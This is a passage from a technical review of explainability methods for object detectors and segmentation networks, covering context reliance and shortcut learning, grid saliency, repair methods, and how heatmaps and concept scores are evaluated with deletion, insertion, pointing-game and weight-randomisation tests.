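They relate this difference to the training data, in which 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Although a surfboard makes a person almost certain, a detector that relied on surfboards to find people would get no help with the other 95%, so it has to learn what people look like in many settings. A person is poor evidence for a surfboard, but training does little to discourage a detector from relying on a person being near every surfboard, because this is wrong in only 3% of cases. An ordinary test set barely reveals the problem, since a detector that missed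 every surfboard without a person could still find 97% of surfboards.

Dreyer and colleagues don't report a similar test for the horse. One could check whether the mask depends on the hurdle by painting the hurdle out or by switching off the channel for vertical bars.

### Grid saliency

An earlier method tests the effect of context on the output directly, without using relevance. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, keep the object, replace everything around it with a constant colour, and search for the smallest part of the background that restores the original prediction. With $R$ as the mask of the object and $f_c$ as the network's score for class $c$, they look for the map $M$ that minimises

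$$\lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{\lVert R \circ \max(f_c(x) - f_c(\tilde x_M),\,0)\rVert_1}{\lVert R \rVert_1}$$

$M$ has values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the background is visible at each point, and $\tilde x_M$ is the resulting image. The first term penalises showing a lot of background, and the second penalises any loss of score inside the object. If the object alone is enough to preserve the score, $M$ can be zero everywhere.

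In one MS COCO picture, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and grid saliency highlighted the context responsible. When Hoyer and colleagues removed that context, the network labelled the cow correctly. Errors like this can be hard to see in the usual accuracy figures. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) points out that a mask can keep a plausible shape while its predicted class becomes unstable, and that overlap measures such as mean IoU can make it hard to tell a wrong outline from a wrong class.

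Hoyer and colleagues also examined street scenes from Cityscapes with a DeepLabV3+ network. The share of important context that lay on bicycles was 22% when the network recognised riders correctly, but 10% when it mistook them for ordinary pedestrians. The share on buildings rose from 11% to 24% in the mistaken cases. In another image, the network labelled a pedestrian's head, shoulders and arms as a rider, and the important context included the handles of the stroller the pedestrian was pushing. These handles look like a bicycle's, which may have contributed to the error.

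Hoyer and colleagues also tested grid saliency, but not LRP, in a setting where the correct answer was known. They trained networks on images of digits in which one digit always appeared with a particular texture in the upper or lower half of the background. More than 90% of the context that grid saliency marked as important lay in the correct half, while three gradient methods did about as well as guessing.

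Grid saliency shows which part of the background matters but not which feature the network recognises there, so it doesn't reveal whether a hurdle matters because of its bars or its colour. It also needs a separate optimisation for each object, which took 80 steps in the Cityscapes experiments. An analyst could use L-CRP to find suspicious channels across a dataset and grid saliency to check the most important cases.

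### What happens when the whole background changes

Recent detectors still depend on context. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, moved objects from MS COCO photographs onto natural backgrounds that contained no other detectable objects. They tested five detectors on images with a single object:

| Detector | Change in missed objects | Change in false detections | Average precision relative to the original images |
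|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | 0.81 |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | 0.87 |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | 0.89 |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | 0.78 |
| YOLO26 | +159% | −48% | 0.93 |

Much of the damage does not show up in average precision. YOLO26 retains 93% of its average precision but misses more than two and a half times as many objects as before.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted the new backgrounds by how often each kind of scene contains the object. In the least compatible fifth, the share of objects with any reasonably placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. L-CRP explains the class logit of an existing box, so if the background helps the detector form the box, the explanation can miss part of the background's effect. This might also help explain why removing the dog had a larger effect than switching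 off its channels.

The detectors did best when object and scene appeared together about as often as chance would predict. The share of objects with a candidate box fell by 9.9% in the most compatible fifth, compared with 3.6% in the middle fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about familiar scenes, such as an object's lighting and size, and that a pasted object may violate them.

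Pasting can create artificial edges, but the pattern persisted with different blending methods and also appeared, more weakly, in unedited photographs. In those photographs, the detectors missed 29–66% more objects in the least compatible scenes than in the middle group. Objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden, which could explain some of the difference.

### When context is a fault

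Using the background is sometimes reasonable. A few dark pixels on a distant road are more likely to be a car than the same pixels in the sky, and a person would use the road as evidence too. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes how neighbouring objects in aerial images usually belong to the same class, so context helps on average but hurts when an object differs from its neighbours. On a damage map, that object could be the one collapsed house in an intact street, which may be the house rescuers most need to find.

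Whether relying on context is a fault therefore depends on whether the link will still hold where the model is used, and on how much harm the exceptions could do. Relying on roads might be reasonable for a traffic camera but dangerous for the flood detector of Heydari and colleagues, because floods can cover roads and carry cars away from them. They didn't measure context scores, so we don't know how much of the relevance of their concepts for floods near vegetation, roads and houses fell outside the water. If much of it did, the network might have trouble with a flooded field that has no trees or buildings nearby.

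A low context score doesn't rule out a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng et al., 2024) found that segmentation networks can rely on calipers, the measurement marks clinicians place on an image. These marks often touch the structure they measure, so some of their relevance may fall inside the mask and count as object relevance.

Lin and colleagues found another shortcut, which arises when training images are centre-cropped and the network uses zero padding, the border of zeros that many convolutions add around their input. The network can use the padding to work out how close a feature is to the edge, and so learn a bias towards objects in the middle. A context score is likely to miss this because the basic LRP rule gives no relevance to zeros. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists further shortcuts in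 medical images, including hospital-specific markers, differences in resolution and demographic attributes. Relying on a marker in the corner would raise the context score, but relying on resolution might not, because resolution affects the object as well as the background.

### Repairing the model

The most direct fix is to add training images that show objects without their usual context, such as surfboards without people. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector after adding about 11,000 altered images, or 9% of the dataset. They tried five kinds of alteration, including new backgrounds and rotated or resized objects. On ordinary test images, missed objects fell by 9–21% and average precision rose by 1.1–2.6%. On altered images, the retrained detectors recovered only part of the performance the original had lost. They also made 22–36% more predictions, so an engineer should check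 how many of the extra boxes are wrong.

Switching off channels needs no retraining, but it can worsen detection of other classes that use the same channels, in this case people. To correct only the surfboard scores, an engineer could run the later layers twice, once normally and once without the person channels, and use the second run only for surfboards. This would take more time, and the detector might miss some surfboards it currently finds.

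If several channels encode the unwanted feature together, the engineer can remove a direction instead. In its simplest form, this replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a' = a - (v^\top a)\,v$$

where $v$ is a concept activation vector of length one for the unwanted feature. Switching off a single channel is the special case in which $v$ has a one for that channel and zeros elsewhere.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five ways to repair image classifiers that rely on a misleading feature. Most need group labels, which give each image's class and whether the misleading feature is present.

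| Method | What it changes | Needs group labels |
|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | Removes the unwanted direction from the activations | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction during retraining | Yes |
| Group DRO | Retrains with a focus on the group with the highest loss | Yes |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a small balanced set | Yes |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds images that explain what would change the prediction | No |

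Delzer and Bender deliberately made the test hard by using little data and a very strong link between the class and the misleading feature. The three explanation-based methods, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD, generally did better than the other two. CFKD was the most consistent, but Bender helped develop it, so a comparison by another group would be valuable. Delzer and Bender note that earlier benchmarks of other repairs had mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

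The need for group labels was a major obstacle, because labelling by hand is often impractical. Delzer and Bender therefore also tried Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups heatmaps and had exposed the watermark shortcut. It worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. Groups are easier to label in detection datasets, because the existing labels often name the other objects in the picture. An engineer can use the MS COCO labels to find surfboards without people automatically, but not horses behind vertical bars, because the bars aren't labelled.

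Choosing between repaired models is also difficult when the exceptions are rare. If a validation set has 200 surfboards and 3% appear without a person, the engineer can test the repair on only six of them. Detecting one more raises the detection rate for that group by 17 percentage points, so one model may score higher than another by chance. Before comparing repairs, the engineer should collect more images of surfboards on racks, car roofs and empty beaches, and keep some of these images out of training.

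## Testing whether heatmaps are right

Nobody knows which pixels a detector really used, so researchers can't compare a heatmap with a correct answer. Instead, they check for effects that should occur if the heatmap is right. For example, covering the bright pixels should weaken the detection, and scrambling the network's weights should change the heatmap. A correct heatmap can still fail such a test and a wrong one can pass, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which properties of a heatmap raise it.

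### Deleting and revealing pixels

A deletion test covers pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, runs the network again after each step and plots the remaining score against the share of the image covered. A smaller area under this curve is better because it means the detection depended on the pixels the heatmap ranked highest. Suppose an image has four equal regions and a detection score of 0.8. If covering them in the heatmap's order lowers the score to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, the area is about 0.18. If the opposite order gives 0.8, 0.75, 0.6 and 0, the area is about 0.64. An insertion test starts from a blank image and reveals pixels in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

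Both tests use only the order of the pixels by relevance. A heatmap that splits relevance 99 to 1 between two regions gets the same result as one that splits it 51 to 49, if the pixel order is the same. LRP is also meant to give each region's share of the evidence, but a good deletion score doesn't confirm that a region with 30% of the relevance supplied 30% of the evidence.

The two tests can also favour different orders. Suppose a detector recognises a car if either of two wheels is visible. In the insertion test, revealing one wheel is enough, so the other can come last without worsening the result. In the deletion test, the score falls only once both wheels are gone, so both should come first.

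*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) introduces VX-CODE, which cuts the image into patches and runs two searches. The insertion search tries adding each remaining patch to those already visible and keeps the one that best restores the detection. The deletion search starts from the full image and removes the patch whose loss most damages the detection. The method can also try two or three patches at once, which helps when they matter only in combination. For one surfboard, the insertion search picked out the board and the surrounding sea, because the sea helps to restore the detection. The deletion search picked out only the board, because covering it destroys the detection fastest.

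Covering pixels also produces pictures unlike anything in the training data. A black square might resemble a car window, so the score can change for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Yamauchi and colleagues compared black patches with blurred ones and got nearly identical results. This is reassuring, but they made the comparison only for their own method.

### Scoring the class and the box

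*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, the industrial study from November 2024, uses a picture of two people to show why a deletion test made for classifiers can fail on a detector. Suppose a heatmap correctly explains the detection of the person on the left. The test gradually covers that person, but the detector still finds the person on the right. A score that records only the class "person" therefore stays high, which makes the heatmap look wrong. The study's corrected measure, D-Deletion, also takes location into account, so a box around the other person no longer counts as the original detection.

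In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) multiply each candidate box's class confidence by its overlap with the target box and keep the highest product. If another person's box doesn't overlap the target person's box, its product is zero, however confident the detector is.

A product hides which factor changed. A confidence of 0.9 with an overlap of 0.5 gives 0.45, and so does a confidence of 0.5 with an overlap of 0.9. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the two curves separately. Their insertion scores for YOLOv3 show why this matters:

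| Method | Class confidence | Box overlap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.894 | 0.794 | 0.733 |
| D-RISE | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.752 |

ODAM is slightly better at finding the pixels that restore the class, and D-RISE is better at finding those that restore the box. D-RISE has the better product of the two scores, so reporting only the product would hide ODAM's advantage on the class.

Overlap falls more slowly than class confidence in deletion tests. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in text, the area under the deletion curve was 0.33 for overlap and 0.09 for class confidence. A detector outputs many candidate boxes, so one of them probably still overlaps the target after the evidence for the object has been deleted.

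Other scores are less sensitive to a loss of confidence. Yamauchi and colleagues multiply the overlap by the cosine similarity between the old and new class probabilities. The cosine ignores how large the probabilities are overall. If those for "surfboard" and "boat" fall from 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.09 and 0.005, the detector is ten times less confident but the cosine stays at 1, whereas the score that Chen and colleagues use would fall to a tenth of its original value.

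### Pointing at the object

Localisation tests compare the heatmap with the labelled object. The pointing game checks whether the brightest pixel falls inside the object's box or mask. The energy-based version measures what share of the heatmap's total brightness falls there.

These scores can differ widely for the same heatmaps. When Yamauchi and colleagues tested D-RISE on DETR, the brightest pixel was inside the box for 88.9% of detections, but on average the box contained only 13.0% of the heatmap's brightness. The energy version also depends on the object's size. If an object fills 60% of the image, a uniformly grey heatmap scores 0.6.

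Neither test runs the detector again after the heatmap is finished. A rectangle drawn around the labelled object would get a perfect score, and a correct heatmap loses points whenever the detector relies on the background.

Yamauchi and colleagues trained DETR to rely on a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the object's box. About 70% of the training images had this marker. In the rest, objects of the same seven classes had neither a marker nor a label, so the detector learned to treat them as background. Its mean average precision was 83.4% on test images with the marker and 34.7% on images without it.

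Suppose a heatmap for an aeroplane puts 70% of its brightness on the marker and 30% on the aeroplane. This matches the detector's behaviour, but the heatmap fails the pointing game because its peak is on the marker, and it scores only 0.3 in the energy version. A heatmap that showed only the aeroplane would get full marks in both tests while hiding the detector's reliance on the marker.

Chen and colleagues use pointing games only for correct detections, because the scores assume that the detector's decision is based on the object. This restriction leaves out some misleading cases, but even then the assumption can fail, because the detector trained with markers can be correct for the wrong reason.

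The deletion test has a different weakness here, because it can give a good score to a heatmap that shows only part of what the detector uses. D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ tended to highlight only the marker, while VX-CODE found both the marker and the aeroplane. Covering either one was enough to ruin the detection, so D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ had better deletion areas for aeroplanes, at 0.014 and 0.016 against 0.034 for VX-CODE (lower is better). In the insertion test, the detector needed to see the aeroplane as well as the marker, and the two methods scored 0.68 and 0.66 against 0.89 for VX-CODE (higher is better). Anyone who suspects that a detector relies on the background should therefore report both tests.

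### A benchmark for segmentation

Researchers have mostly judged heatmaps for segmentation by eye. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, propose a benchmark with four kinds of measurement. It starts from the average probability $s$ of the target class inside the object's labelled mask. To test the pixels inside the mask, it replaces the 20% that the heatmap ranks highest with the mean colour and measures the relative drop. It then does the same with the 20% ranked highest outside the mask:

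$$D_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{s - s_{\mathrm{in}}}{s}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{s - s_{\mathrm{out}}}{s}, \qquad \mathrm{leakage} = \frac{|D_{\mathrm{out}}|}{|D_{\mathrm{in}}|}$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the average probabilities after each replacement. A large $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ is evidence for the heatmap, and a $D_{\mathrm{out}}$ far from zero is evidence against it. Robustness is the correlation between heatmaps before and after a small change to the image, such as noise, blur or mirroring. The fourth measurement is the time per explanation.

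Sakib and colleagues tested DeepLabV3, FCN and the smaller LRASPP on Pascal VOC 2012 and SBD. They compared two gradient methods, Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM, with region intervention, which covers the cells of a grid one at a time and records how far $s$ falls. Their own method, DEA, combines Seg-XRes-CAM with region intervention. They did not include LRP in the comparison.

Region intervention had the best deletion scores inside the mask and the smallest changes outside it. Seg-XRes-CAM was the fastest and most robust. DEA fell between the two and beat Seg-XRes-CAM at deletion in all 17 runs. The benchmark also includes an insertion test inside the mask, and its ranking was very different:

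| Method | Insertion, SBD | Insertion, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| DEA | 0.114 | 0.074 |
| Region intervention | 0.097 | 0.031 |

The method that scored best at deletion scored worst at insertion. Sakib and colleagues observe that insertion tends to favour broad heatmaps, and they don't rank methods by it alone. The gradient methods' scores on SBD also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Region intervention has a built-in advantage at deletion because it makes its heatmap by covering regions and measuring the same drop that the test measures.

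On Pascal VOC, the average change outside the mask for Seg-XRes-CAM was 0.982, mostly because of DeepLabV3, which averaged about 2.565, compared with 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so an average of 2.565 means that covering the background raised the probability in some images and more than tripled it in at least one. This happens easily when the probability starts near zero, since a rise from 0.02 to 0.10 is a change of 400%. The benchmark takes its target from the labels, not the network's prediction, so it can include objects that the network barely recognised, which may account for much of DeepLabV3's high average.

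A correct heatmap can also have high leakage. Suppose a network uses the road to recognise a bus, and the average bus probability in the mask is 0.8. One heatmap correctly ranks the road as the most important part of the background, and covering the road lowers the probability to 0.6, a drop of 25%. Another ranks a patch of sky first, and covering the sky lowers the probability to 0.76, a drop of 5%. If $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ is 50% for both, leakage is 0.5 for the first heatmap and 0.1 for the second, which looks better because it missed the road.

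The test also covers the top 20% of background pixels, even if they receive hardly any credit in the heatmap. It therefore measures the network's dependence on context at least as much as the heatmap's accuracy. A better sign that the heatmap is wrong would be background pixels that receive a lot of credit although covering them changes nothing.

### Which methods lead on COCO detectors

Yamauchi and colleagues averaged deletion and insertion areas over 1,000 confident detections in MS COCO for each detector:

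| Method | DETR, insertion | DETR, deletion | Faster R-CNN, insertion | Faster R-CNN, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.535 | 0.311 | 0.648 | 0.293 |
| ODAM | 0.659 | 0.150 | 0.854 | 0.148 |
| D-RISE | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.867 | 0.152 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.871 | 0.114 | 0.900 | 0.126 |
| VX-CODE, three patches at a time | 0.909 | 0.052 | 0.922 | 0.067 |

VX-CODE has the best score in every column, but its search optimises the same score that the test reports. It also uses a separate patch order for each test, while the other methods have to use one heatmap for both. The search is also slow, taking 96 seconds per detection on an RTX A6000 graphics processor even with only two patches at a time and shortcuts to save computation.

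Visual Precision Search, the method of Chen and colleagues, works in a similar way but produces a single order. It cuts the image into about 100 irregular regions and picks them one by one. Each choice maximises the sum of two terms: the detection score when only the chosen regions are visible, and one minus the score when only those regions are hidden. The first term resembles the insertion test and the second the deletion test. When Chen and colleagues used only the first term on Grounding DINO, insertion was 0.537 and deletion was 0.080. With only the second, insertion fell to 0.363 but deletion improved to 0.038. Each term mainly improved the score on the test it resembles, so part of the method's lead comes from optimising for the tests.

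Yamauchi and colleagues compared Visual Precision Search and VX-CODE directly on 500 DETR detections. Visual Precision Search scored slightly better on insertion (0.908 against 0.900), while VX-CODE scored better on deletion, where lower is better (0.058 against 0.088).

PhaseWin, which Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, speeds up Visual Precision Search by discarding unpromising regions early. These are the results for Grounding DINO on MS COCO:

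| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Runs of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.310 | 0.052 | – |
| D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.040 | 5,000 |
| Visual Precision Search, 100 regions | 0.546 | 0.038 | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 0.514 | 0.041 | 2,853 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 0.479 | 0.042 | 537 |

According to its abstract, PhaseWin achieves over 95% of the slower search's faithfulness with 20% of the computation. On MS COCO with 100 regions, it reached 94% of the slower search's insertion score with 28% of the detector runs. With 50 regions, it reached 92% with 21% of the runs. These results fall short of the abstract's figures, but the saving is still useful. With 50 regions, PhaseWin also scored higher than D-RISE on insertion while running the detector about a ninth as often.

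*EIVE* avoids the search altogether by reading its heatmap from the attention in a detection transformer's decoder. The paper, from June 2026, compares five such detectors. On Deformable DETR, the results were:

| Method | Insertion, class | Deletion, class | Pointing game | Energy version | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.273 | 0.332 | 0.751 | 0.301 | 0.23 |
| D-RISE | 0.270 | 0.320 | 0.690 | 0.101 | 42.4 |
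| Visual Precision Search | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.332 | 0.213 | 110.9 |
| EIVE | 0.387 | 0.321 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.08 |

EIVE is by far the fastest method here and generally does best at insertion and localisation, though not at deletion. However, ODAM beat it in the pointing game on the detector DINO, with 0.819 against EIVE's 0.726, and Visual Precision Search had higher class insertion scores on DETR and DAB-DETR. The paper also proposes an extra training step that penalises a detector's attention to areas far from the object. This makes the localisation scores even harder to interpret, because training a detector to focus on the object would tend to raise them regardless of how good the explanation method is.

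Scores from different papers aren't comparable. Yamauchi and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.839 and a deletion score of 0.149 for D-RISE on DETR, while *EIVE* reports 0.177 and 0.773 for the class. Visual Precision Search scores at least 95% in the pointing game on the MS COCO detectors its developers tested, but only 28–40% in *EIVE*. The papers use different detectors, numbers of regions and definitions of the score, but the gaps are so large that the implementation probably matters too.

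None of the four comparisons includes LRP. Yamauchi and colleagues cite the L-CRP study by Dreyer and colleagues but don't test the method, so these tables don't show whether an L-CRP heatmap would score closer to ODAM or to VX-CODE. The most direct comparison would be with ODAM and EIVE, since they, like LRP, work without repeated masking.

### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that traces the outlines in a photograph can look convincing without depending on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer from the output downwards. The other trains the network on shuffled labels. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

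In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied these tests to Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. They explained both class scores and box coordinates with two gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, and with smoothed versions of both. They did not test LRP. The outcome depended more on the detector than on the explanation method, and EfficientDet-D0 passed with few problems whichever method they used. Sensitivity varied between classes too. A method that passes on one detector therefore needs testing again on another.

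VX-CODE passes the weight test on DETR. After the weights were randomised, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps was close to zero. Their structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.14 for insertion and 0.31 for deletion.

The test can detect heatmaps that don't depend on the network's weights. Passing it doesn't show that a heatmap uses the weights correctly, because a method that draws random noise would also pass.

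### The dispute over the z+ rule

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that many methods of this family, including LRP with the z+ rule, are largely insensitive to a network's later layers. When they randomised those layers, the heatmaps stayed much the same. They explained this mathematically by noting that the z+ rule uses only positive contributions, so passing relevance down a layer means multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. Under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

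Two units per layer are enough to show the effect. Suppose the z+ rule sends 70% of unit A's relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B. Of unit B's relevance, it sends 40% to A and 60% to B. The table shows the percentages that arrive at A and B if every layer has these proportions:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at A | All relevance starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 and 30 | 40 and 60 |
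| 2 | 61 and 39 | 52 and 48 |
| 3 | 58 and 42 | 56 and 44 |

The starting points were opposites, but after three layers they give almost the same explanation. Conservation doesn't prevent this, since every row adds up to 100. The epsilon rule can avoid it because it also passes on negative shares, which can preserve or even enlarge differences.

The argument fits the nearly identical "dog" and "cat" heatmaps that Tsunakawa and colleagues found in SSD. It also matters for L-CRP, because Dreyer and colleagues use z+ for most convolutional layers. The problem is more limited in a detector because relevance can reach only the pixels that feed into the chosen output, so boxes in different places still get different heatmaps. Relevance also passes through only a few layers before reaching a late channel, so the channel's score has fewer layers in which to converge than the heatmap drawn from it.

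In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) object to the randomisation tests. They point out that these tests rank methods differently from tests of faithfulness to the model's output, and show that uninformative heatmaps can score highly. They also argue that a correct heatmap should partly survive when only the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers still produce the same activations, and channels with large activations are likely to contribute strongly whatever weights follow. If one channel has an activation of 10 and another 0.1, the first will usually dominate the output when their random weights are of similar size. A heatmap that still highlights the first channel's evidence then describes the randomised network correctly.

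Binder helped develop LRP, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the objection holds regardless. A similar heatmap after randomisation doesn't prove that the method is faulty, and the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods.

But the objection doesn't refute the argument about matrices, because repeated use of z+ can erase the difference between two starting points even in a trained network, where nothing is random. How much of the difference is lost depends on the architecture and the number of layers, so the analyst has to check by explaining the same box for its runner-up class. If the two z+ heatmaps are nearly identical, they can still show which evidence the classes share, but not why the detector chose one class over the other.

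### Images with a known answer

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests heatmaps on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. A network answers questions about each scene, such as what colour the small cube is. The question identifies the cube and the software records which pixels belong to it, so one score can measure how much of the positive relevance falls on the cube. A second score selects the most relevant pixels, as many as the cube contains, and counts how many lie inside it.

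This localisation test gives a better reason to expect the evidence on the object, but not a conclusive one, because a network may process other shapes to rule them out before it identifies the cube. CLEVR-XAI therefore also scores heatmaps against a mask of all the objects. Yamauchi and colleagues applied a similar idea to detectors by planting a marker, but the effect of a planted feature is known only if the experimenter checks what happens without it.

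Different LRP rules can score best on CLEVR-XAI and in deletion tests. LRP with the z+ rule in the convolutional layers did well on CLEVR-XAI, probably because its heatmaps are less noisy. Suppose the epsilon rule gives the object a relevance of 6 and two neighbouring background pixels 4 and −4. Only 60% of the positive relevance is then on the object. If z+ gives the object 5.5 and the background 0.5, the object's share is 92%. A deletion test that covers whole patches wouldn't show this difference. The 4 and −4 cancel within their patch, so the test covers the object first with either heatmap.

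Evidence against a class has the opposite effect. Suppose a third patch lowers the score by 3. The epsilon rule can give it −3 and rank it last, which improves the results of both the deletion and insertion tests. The score stays low for longer after the object is deleted and rises sooner when the object is inserted. The z+ rule ignores negative contributions, so it may not distinguish this patch from an irrelevant one. An analyst who picks a rule by its CLEVR-XAI score may therefore get a clean heatmap that doesn't show why a detector was unsure.

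## Testing whether concept scores and prototypes are right

CRP gives each channel a score, and a user who sees 2.5 for wheels and 0.5 for road will conclude that the wheels mattered more. The usual way to test this is to switch off channels while leaving the image unchanged. Covering pixels is a poor test because the same pixels feed many channels.

### Concept flipping and insertion

Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call this test concept flipping. For one prediction and one layer, they

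1. rank the channels by relevance,
2. set the top channel's activations to zero and run the later layers again,
3. record how far the output has fallen, using the class logit of the chosen box or the average logit over the mask, and
4. continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier channels off.

Concept insertion starts with every channel at zero and restores the original activations, most relevant first. In both tests, the output changes early if the ranking is good.

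Take the car with a logit of 4 again, in which wheels contributed 2.5, windows 1.0 and road 0.5. Suppose the layer has a fourth channel, which responds strongly to pedestrians beside the car and contributes nothing to the car's box. Suppose also that the order by activation is pedestrians, road, wheels, windows. The table shows the total fall in the logit after each step:

| Channels off | Ranked by relevance | Ranked by activation |
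|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 (wheels) | 0 (pedestrians) |
| 2 | 3.5 (windows) | 0.5 (road) |
| 3 | 4.0 (road) | 3.0 (wheels) |
| 4 | 4.0 (pedestrians) | 4.0 (windows) |
| Area over the curve | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The area over the curve is the average fall during the whole process, with straight lines drawn between the steps. A random order would average 2.0 here, so ranking by activation does worse than chance.

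In this example, insertion would give the same two areas because the contributions add up. In a real network, the later layers combine channels in more complicated ways, so the two tests can disagree.

### Results for the four networks

Dreyer and colleagues ran both tests on 100 random predictions in each of about 20 layers per network, and averaged the areas over the layers. These are the results for flipping, where higher is better:

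| Score used for ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Relevance, epsilon rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Relevance, gamma rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| Relevance, z+ rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

Gradients and all three LRP rules outperform both kinds of activation in every network, but by varying margins. The z+ rule, which Dreyer and colleagues use for most of their pictures, is about 50% ahead of activation on the UNet but only about 20% ahead on DeepLabV3+ and YOLOv6. The columns aren't comparable because some networks produce larger logits than others and skip connections let part of the signal bypass a layer.

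Insertion results are similar except on YOLOv6, where mean activation scores 1.35. That is better than the gradient (1.19) and almost as good as the epsilon rule (1.37), but well below the gamma rule (1.72). Relevance therefore doesn't improve on activation under every rule, and an analyst should run both tests on the network being studied.

### Noisy and concise explanations

A ranking can do well in these tests and still be hard to read, so Dreyer and colleagues measure two more properties. They first scale the scores for each prediction so that their absolute values add up to 100%.

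Variation is the standard deviation of a channel's share across predictions of the same class, averaged over channels and classes. If the wheel channel has shares of 58%, 60% and 62% for three cars, its standard deviation is 2 percentage points. With shares of 40%, 60% and 80%, it is 20. The other measure is the familiar share of channels that hold 80% of the total score. All four measures for YOLOv6 are:

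| Score | Flipping | Insertion | Variation | Channels for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 27.3% |
| Epsilon rule | 1.45 | 1.37 | 0.94 | 22.5% |
| Gamma rule | 1.34 | 1.72 | 0.56 | 17.8% |
| z+ rule | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.39 | 21.9% |
| Maximum activation | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.22 | 44.4% |
| Mean activation | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 49.2% |

Dreyer and colleagues judge the gamma rule to be a good compromise in most of their experiments, and these figures support that view. Compared with the epsilon rule, its flipping score is 8% lower, but its variation is 40% lower and it needs fewer channels. The z+ rule varies even less than the gamma rule but has a lower flipping score. The gamma rule needs the fewest channels in every network except YOLOv5.

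Neither measure of conciseness shows whether an explanation is correct. A method that gave all the relevance to one random channel would need the fewest channels. A method that gave every car the same scores would have no variation, leaving PCX nothing to cluster. Some variation is also real, since a detector may use different features for an ambulance than for a dark saloon. Activations vary little partly because a channel responds whenever its feature is present.

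The variation results are also evidence against a common method for making heatmaps, which applies the epsilon rule in the upper layers and more stable rules in the lower ones. Epsilon scores were noisiest in the lower layers, but Dreyer and colleagues also found noisy scores in upper layers, such as layer 20 of the UNet. The method can therefore produce unstable channel scores even when the heatmap is clean.

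### The flood networks

In March 2026, Heydari and colleagues repeated the flipping and insertion tests on PIDNet and YOLOv6s6 with 100 validation samples. They tested every eighth convolutional layer of YOLOv6s6, but only the last four of PIDNet.

The broad ranking was the same. The epsilon rule, gradients and Grad-CAM did best, while activation was only slightly better than a random order. This extends the result to drone images and to another segmentation network. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Lapuschkin worked on both.

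It is no coincidence that the epsilon rule and gradient-based scores do similarly well. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny and the sum $z_j$ includes the bias, the epsilon rule gives

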